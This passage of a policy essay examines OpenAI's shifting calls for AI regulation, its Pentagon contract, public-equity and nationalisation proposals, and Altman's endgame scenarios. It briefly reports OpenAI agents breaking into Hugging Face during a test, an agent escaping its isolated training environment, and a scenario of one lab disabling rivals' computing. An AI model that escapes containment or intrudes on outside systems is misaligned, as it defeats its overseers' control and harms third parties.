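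For a common yardstick they suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier as part of a call for industry-wide limits, reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each piece that actually came next. Over N pieces,

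perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p).

If the model gave the right word a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. With a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, so a lower score is better. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

The measure would make it easier to judge a model before it is fully trained, because developers can forecast its perplexity fairly well from smaller training runs and follow the score during the main one. A shared limit would still require labs to use the same text, divide it the same way and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also misses some of what makes a model dangerous, because further training on tasks or access to software tools can make a model far more capable without improving its score. It has no natural human reference point either,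 since Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models beat people at predicting the next word.

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian researcher on online learning, called the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That slightly overstates it, because a lab that honestly applied the second principle would have to stop whenever it could not demonstrate adequate safeguards. But until someone sets a numerical threshold and appoints someone to judge compliance, each lab would decide for itself, much as OpenAI does under the Charter's stop-and-assist clause.

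| Statement | Binding? | Enforcer | Across borders? | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, July 2024 | No | None named | Yes, led by democracies | Not specified |
| White House submission, March 2025 | No | None; federal partnership | No | Companies that volunteer |
| Recommendations, November 2025 | Mostly not | Executive agencies would coordinate | Yes, several countries | Mainly frontier labs |
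| Federal blueprint, June 2026 | Tests and audits, yes; their verdict, no | Federal government, with CAISI as evaluator | Compatible national rules | Most capable models |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Not specified | International organisation, powers undefined | Yes | Leading AI projects |
| Lehane, September 2026 | Yes | Federal government; states until Congress acts | Compatible standards | A handful of labs |
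| Limits on superintelligence, November 2026 | By agreement among labs | None named | Not specified | Every frontier lab |

### What the US government has been willing to do

The federal government already tests some of OpenAI's models, but the testing is voluntary. In August 2024 the company signed an agreement giving CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Voluntary reviews can help a company that wants to find its mistakes, but they don't put pressure on a company that doesn't want to look for them.

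Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Most of the leading labs are American, so an international organisation like the one Altman and Pachocki described could not slow frontier development without the US government's consent.

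At home, the administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Lehane asked for mandatory rules, President Trump unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by their own boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence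 Force"*).

This makes OpenAI's requests harder to interpret. A company risks little by asking for strict federal rules if the White House is unlikely to impose them. On the other hand, the accord was close to the voluntary partnership OpenAI had sought in March 2025, and by the time of the accord OpenAI was publicly asking for more.

### Did OpenAI retreat and return under pressure?

Critics say OpenAI called for regulation when it was hypothetical, resisted it when a bill was close to passing, and came to support it once events left the company little choice. Its leaders' political spending adds to their suspicion. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. They were also among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict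 state rules on AI. Its targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. Lehane now lists the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI has supported.

Brockman made these donations personally, and he can disagree with the policies of a company he helps run. But he is OpenAI's president and co-signed the November post on limits. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill could reasonably give more weight to his donations than to OpenAI's endorsement.

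OpenAI attributes the change to a jump in capabilities. Lehane cited its Astra model's abilities, early signs that AI was speeding up research, and agents that could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. This is a good reason to want rules sooner, and it fits OpenAI's long-standing view that the strictest rules should wait for more dangerous systems. It explains OpenAI's position in 2024 and 2025 less well. Altman had argued for licensing in 2023 because he expected capabilities to jump, and a government that waits for the jump has to build its institutions in a hurry. Lehane himself warned in September that the time to build them was running out.

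Embarrassment may also have played a part. Stanciuc noted that in July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Two months later Lehane was calling for a legal duty to notify any organisation whose security a model had circumvented during development or evaluation. Then in September an agent escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was training it, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", in the words Constantin quoted. Such accidents put pressure on OpenAI, but they are also evidence of what its models can do, so pressure and new evidence overlap as explanations for the change.

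OpenAI's record on state laws is mixed as well. While California's SB 53 was pending in August 2025, Lehane asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI much of the bill's effect. A year later, he counted SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported. His support for Illinois's SB 315 is more substantial because, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, that law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

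OpenAI has most consistently argued for a single federal standard. It used that argument against SB 1047 in 2024, asked for relief from state laws in 2025, and proposed pre-emption again in June 2026. The federal standard it proposes has changed from voluntary cooperation to compulsory tests and audits. If Congress adopted the June blueprint in full, OpenAI would face more scrutiny than it does now. But states would lose the power to set stricter rules on frontier safety, and no federal official would gain the power to stop a release.

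## Who does Altman say should own or run superintelligence?

Altman has not settled on an owner for superintelligence. He has said that AGI might be better as a government project, offered the public a small stake in private companies, and told his staff that he favours international oversight, which would leave those companies privately owned. He has more consistently opposed control by one company or a few.

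### A government project

A dispute over military AI led to Altman's remarks on a government project. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon said it would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

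The next day Altman took questions on X, many of which touched on nationalisation. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He said it had long seemed that way to him, but he did not think a government project was likely on the current trajectory. He also thought a "close partnership" between governments and AI companies was very important, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

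Altman did not propose a government project or say how one would work, and he had not pushed for one before. In 2015 he wanted a private sponsor and a nonprofit owner. In 2023 he left two options open, one of which was a project set up by governments.

A government can also take considerable control without buying anything. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to impose its terms on Anthropic. Cassel recounts in *Sam Altman wonders* that Fortune's AI editor called this a kind of "soft nationalization".

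OpenAI's agreement is closer to an ordinary supply contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes contract terms that allow the military to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It kept control of how it trains the models and which requests they refuse. The models run only in the cloud, so the military does not get a copy to install in a drone. OpenAI engineers with security clearance work alongside the users.

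If an analyst asks a model to sort intercepted foreign messages, OpenAI's software checks the request, and the model may refuse it. If the model answers, the military decides what to do with the answer, including whether to attack someone. Altman said OpenAI would switch the service off if the Pentagon broke the rules, but not "because we disagree with a particular (legal military) decision", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. A few days later he told employees that the company does not "get to make operational decisions", according to Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026).

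Lawyers and staff disagreed about how firm OpenAI's limits were. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the existing surveillance and weapons rules, even if those rules later changed. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI partly disagreed in Kahn's reporting. He thought the surveillance laws seemed to bind the Pentagon, but that it could rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. Leo Gao, an OpenAI safety researcher, called the additional limits "window dressing".

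During the session on X, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company could not stop agencies from buying commercial data about Americans, such as phone locations. OpenAI quickly closed this gap, announcing new wording on 2 March that bars deliberate tracking of Americans with its models, including through purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI says it cannot publish the full contract because the system is classified, and The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders therefore have to trust its assurances.

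Altman defended the arrangement on democratic grounds. He said that elected leaders should hold the power and that he was terrified by the thought of AI companies acting as if they outranked the government. But he said he would also be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. He pledged that OpenAI would not take part in such surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution" (Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026)). OpenAI's leadership would then be deciding what the Constitution allows, rather than the government. Altman therefore accepts that a company may sometimes refuse an elected government. He differs from Anthropic over how many refusals to write into a contract, and he said Anthropic may have wanted more operational control than OpenAI did.

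Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?* raised another problem with deferring to Washington. OpenAI sells to people all over the world, and its mission is to benefit all of humanity, but most of those people would have no say because they cannot vote in American elections.

Some writers doubt that a government needs to own AI to get what it wants from it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI to electricity, which every army depends on but which mostly private firms developed and still supply. The government is "a mere customer" for electricity, as it is for steel and computing. The Anthropic dispute shows a weakness in this comparison. Electricity companies don't tell the army which operations it may power, but an AI developer can train its product to refuse, and a government that dislikes the refusals may try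 to force the developer to comply.

### Public computers and private losses

In November 2025 Altman distinguished between what governments should own and what they should pay for. OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and its annualised revenue was just over $20 billion. After an OpenAI executive suggested the government might help finance this, Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", as quoted in CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025). He said that if OpenAI failed and could not fix its mistakes, it should go out of business and other companies would carry on.

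Altman wanted governments to build and own their own computing power. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* quotes him calling this a "strategic national reserve of computing power". The government would decide how to use the reserve and would keep the gains. He also supported loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, and thought the state might have to act as insurer of last resort in a catastrophe such as a national cyberattack.

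A state that owned enough computers could influence the pace of AI by deciding who trained models on them. But it would not own the models, and it might still have to hire OpenAI to use the computers.

Critics saw little difference between government support for OpenAI and support for its industry. Senator Elizabeth Warren worried that OpenAI was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees" (Warren, in *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*). The Decoder (2025) argued that loans or guarantees for the whole sector would still shift financial risk onto the public, and that a dominant company like OpenAI would benefit most. Altman answered that chip factories serve national security, while data centres for a single company serve its owners.

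### A public share of the profits

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper on AI policy. "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" suggested taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week. It also proposed a public wealth fund to give the public some of the gains from AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), AI companies would supply part of the starting money, a national manager would invest it in AI firms and other businesses adopting the technology, and citizens would receive the returns directly.

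Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues that if machines do more of the work, more income goes to the people who own them and less to people who live on wages, so the remedy is to make everyone an owner.

The usual comparison is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth but doesn't give them a vote on where oil companies drill.

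Altman first pitched the idea of public shareholdings to Trump in early 2025, according to reporting by the news site NOTUS summarised in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). In June 2026 he asked to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just announced a plan for the public to own 50% of the big AI companies. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman supported public equity and offered to work with Sanders on the general idea, but would not support 50%.

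The percentage mattered to Sanders because he wanted the public to have decision-making power as well as income. His bill would put half the voting shares into a fund, and he wrote that the government could then block company decisions that might harm Americans.

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed a much smaller figure. Under the plan, as described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, every leading American lab would put 5% of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave it in March. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. No other lab had said it would take part.

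Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. For about 340 million people, that is $340 billion a year, or just under 5% of the fund. At the same rate, a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year. Contributions from other labs and growth in OpenAI's value would increase the payments, but they would have to be far larger to replace anyone's wages.

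A 5% stake would also bring little control. If the shares carried votes, the holders of the other 95% could outvote the government. Even half of OpenAI's ordinary shares might not bring control, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors through its special share. Sanders's bill would have to override that arrangement to give the public the power he promised.

The stake might even make the government less willing to regulate OpenAI. If the government delayed a dangerous model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, a fund that owned 5% of the company would lose more than $4 billion. Officials can already stop a release without owning shares. US export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for most of June 2026, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

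Some critics thought the April paper was meant to keep stricter rules away. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment's technology programme, wrote that changes this large would require hard political work, and that publishing the ideas without doing that work provided "cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the ideas instead. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* criticised the section on helping workers to start companies with AI for giving the government nothing to do and reading like a pitch for OpenAI's products.

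OpenAI presented the paper as a "starting point for discussion" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who wanted to develop the ideas. It later said it had received more than 400 responses (OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026)). Some critics also liked parts of the paper. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has accused OpenAI of intimidating its opponents, told Goldman that the suggestions on audits and incident reporting were good and that the paper was less vague than earlier ones. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind, but did not want the company to settle the discussion it had started.

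Leicht's charge is hardest to answer on the wealth fund. Altman went beyond publicity by taking the idea to the president, two cabinet secretaries and Sanders. But under the version he took to them, OpenAI would give up 5% of its equity and keep its management.

### The argument over nationalisation

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders make a case for full public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). They argue that the two labs may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors' open models are free and only slightly worse. They say the government should take over the labs if investors give up on them.

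The proposal would split each company in two. A national laboratory supervised by Congress would develop the models, and the data centres would run like public utilities, with regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders point out that the United States already runs national laboratories and supercomputing centres, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have public AI labs. They think public ownership would make the models more transparent, free them from advertisers and end the waste of rival companies training similar systems.

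Altman's November 2025 post takes the opposite view, that if OpenAI fails, it should disappear and leave the work to its competitors. Schneier and Sanders's plan also depends on the companies failing, so it doesn't cover the case where they become enormously profitable, which is when private control of superintelligence would be most worrying. They want their laboratories to make AI useful to the public instead of pursuing AGI, which they consider fanciful. They are therefore proposing public ownership of today's AI and an end to the attempt to build superintelligence, at least in those laboratories.

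David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, objects to state ownership of any kind. He wrote on X that he could "almost support" Bernie Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public about job losses. But he warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government already under way. He said a central government AI could watch citizens, rewrite history, and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. He thought the United States might beat China in the AI race but end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

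Schneier and Sanders would reply that Congress can supervise a public lab more closely than investors supervise a private one. That supervision depends on Congress being willing to restrain a president who controls the lab, and Sacks is worried about the years when it is not. His objection is much weaker against a small fund that pays dividends, since the government would not be running anything. The objection also applies to private companies that sell to the government. Under the Pentagon agreement, one safeguard is a private company's refusal to support social credit, but a government can pressure a supplier, as Anthropic found.

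### A merged project or a single winner

At a staff meeting in October 2026, Altman described three possible endings to the AI race. The Information reported his remarks in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, citing people with knowledge of them, so the wording is less certain than in his own posts.

Altman favoured eventually having an international organisation like the IAEA enforce safety standards on all the frontier labs. This would change who sets the rules but not who owns the labs.

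He called another the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had suggested something similar about ten years earlier. The plan resembles CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together. The main AI companies would in effect merge, or pool their results, and the joint body would supply new models to the countries taking part. This is close to the joint project in OpenAI's 2023 proposal.

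Altman called the last scenario the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, one developer achieves recursive self-improvement first, becomes immensely rich, and uses its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI). "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

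龙's Chinese summary of the report, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, adds that Altman included this plan only for completeness, and that some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic, whose leading figures have had ties to Yudkowsky. If it was a dig, Anthropic's lobbying is evidence against it. Anthropic had sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt a lab's training or use of a model in cases of extreme danger, and a company planning to crush its rivals would have little reason to want such a law.

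Altman told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for. The international body and the merger both need companies or governments to act together, and until they do, he said, OpenAI could not give way to its competitors. He and Pachocki had described this competitive pressure in June. If every lab reasons this way, none slows down, even if all would prefer to. This helps explain why, as Constantin reported in November, Altman and Brockman asked the labs to agree on limits together.

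It is also hard to reconcile with the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival and help it, even if no one else does the same. Altman could say that no rival has yet met the clause's conditions, but OpenAI decides whether one has.

### Many developers and many users

Altman's public warnings about concentrated power grew broader during 2026. In April he contrasted a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people. In June Altman and Pachocki opposed concentration "among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Altman had said in February that a single national AGI project might be better, but such a project would be hard to reconcile with the June statement unless other countries and the public shared control of it.

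In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports that Altman worried that AI could escape human control, but also that people would be so frightened of this that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and as a rejection of his calls for regulation. It is doubtful that Altman was rejecting those calls, since OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules less than three weeks later.

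Altman's main remedy is wide access to AI. He and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and they compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. Access does spread one kind of power, because someone whose AI can handle contracts and accounts can start a business that once needed a staff. Altman expects a boom in small companies for this reason.

A person using a model on OpenAI's servers does not control the AI itself. OpenAI decides how it is trained, what it refuses, what it costs and when to withdraw it. Even the Pentagon, one of the most powerful customers in the world, had to leave training and refusals to OpenAI, and an ordinary subscriber has far less bargaining power. OpenAI can also use its most capable systems internally before anyone else gets them. With electricity, by contrast, many rural Americans eventually got their power from cooperatives that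 they owned.

Competition also gives users leverage, because they can leave. After OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, some ChatGPT users campaigned for a switch to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. That put pressure on OpenAI within days. But users can punish a company only for what they know about, and leaving works only while a rival's product is about as good.

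Publishing a model's weights would go further, since people could then run and alter the model without the developer's permission. OpenAI released two such models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed. It has a commercial reason to do this and also a safety reason, because nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. heise noted that a warning about concentrated power is awkward coming from a company that is now among the most powerful in its industry.

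Altman's aims also conflict. With more independent developers, each would have less power, but more of them would have to agree to slow down, and an inspectorate would have more places to watch. A merged project would make slowing down much easier, but it would give a single institution control of superintelligence.
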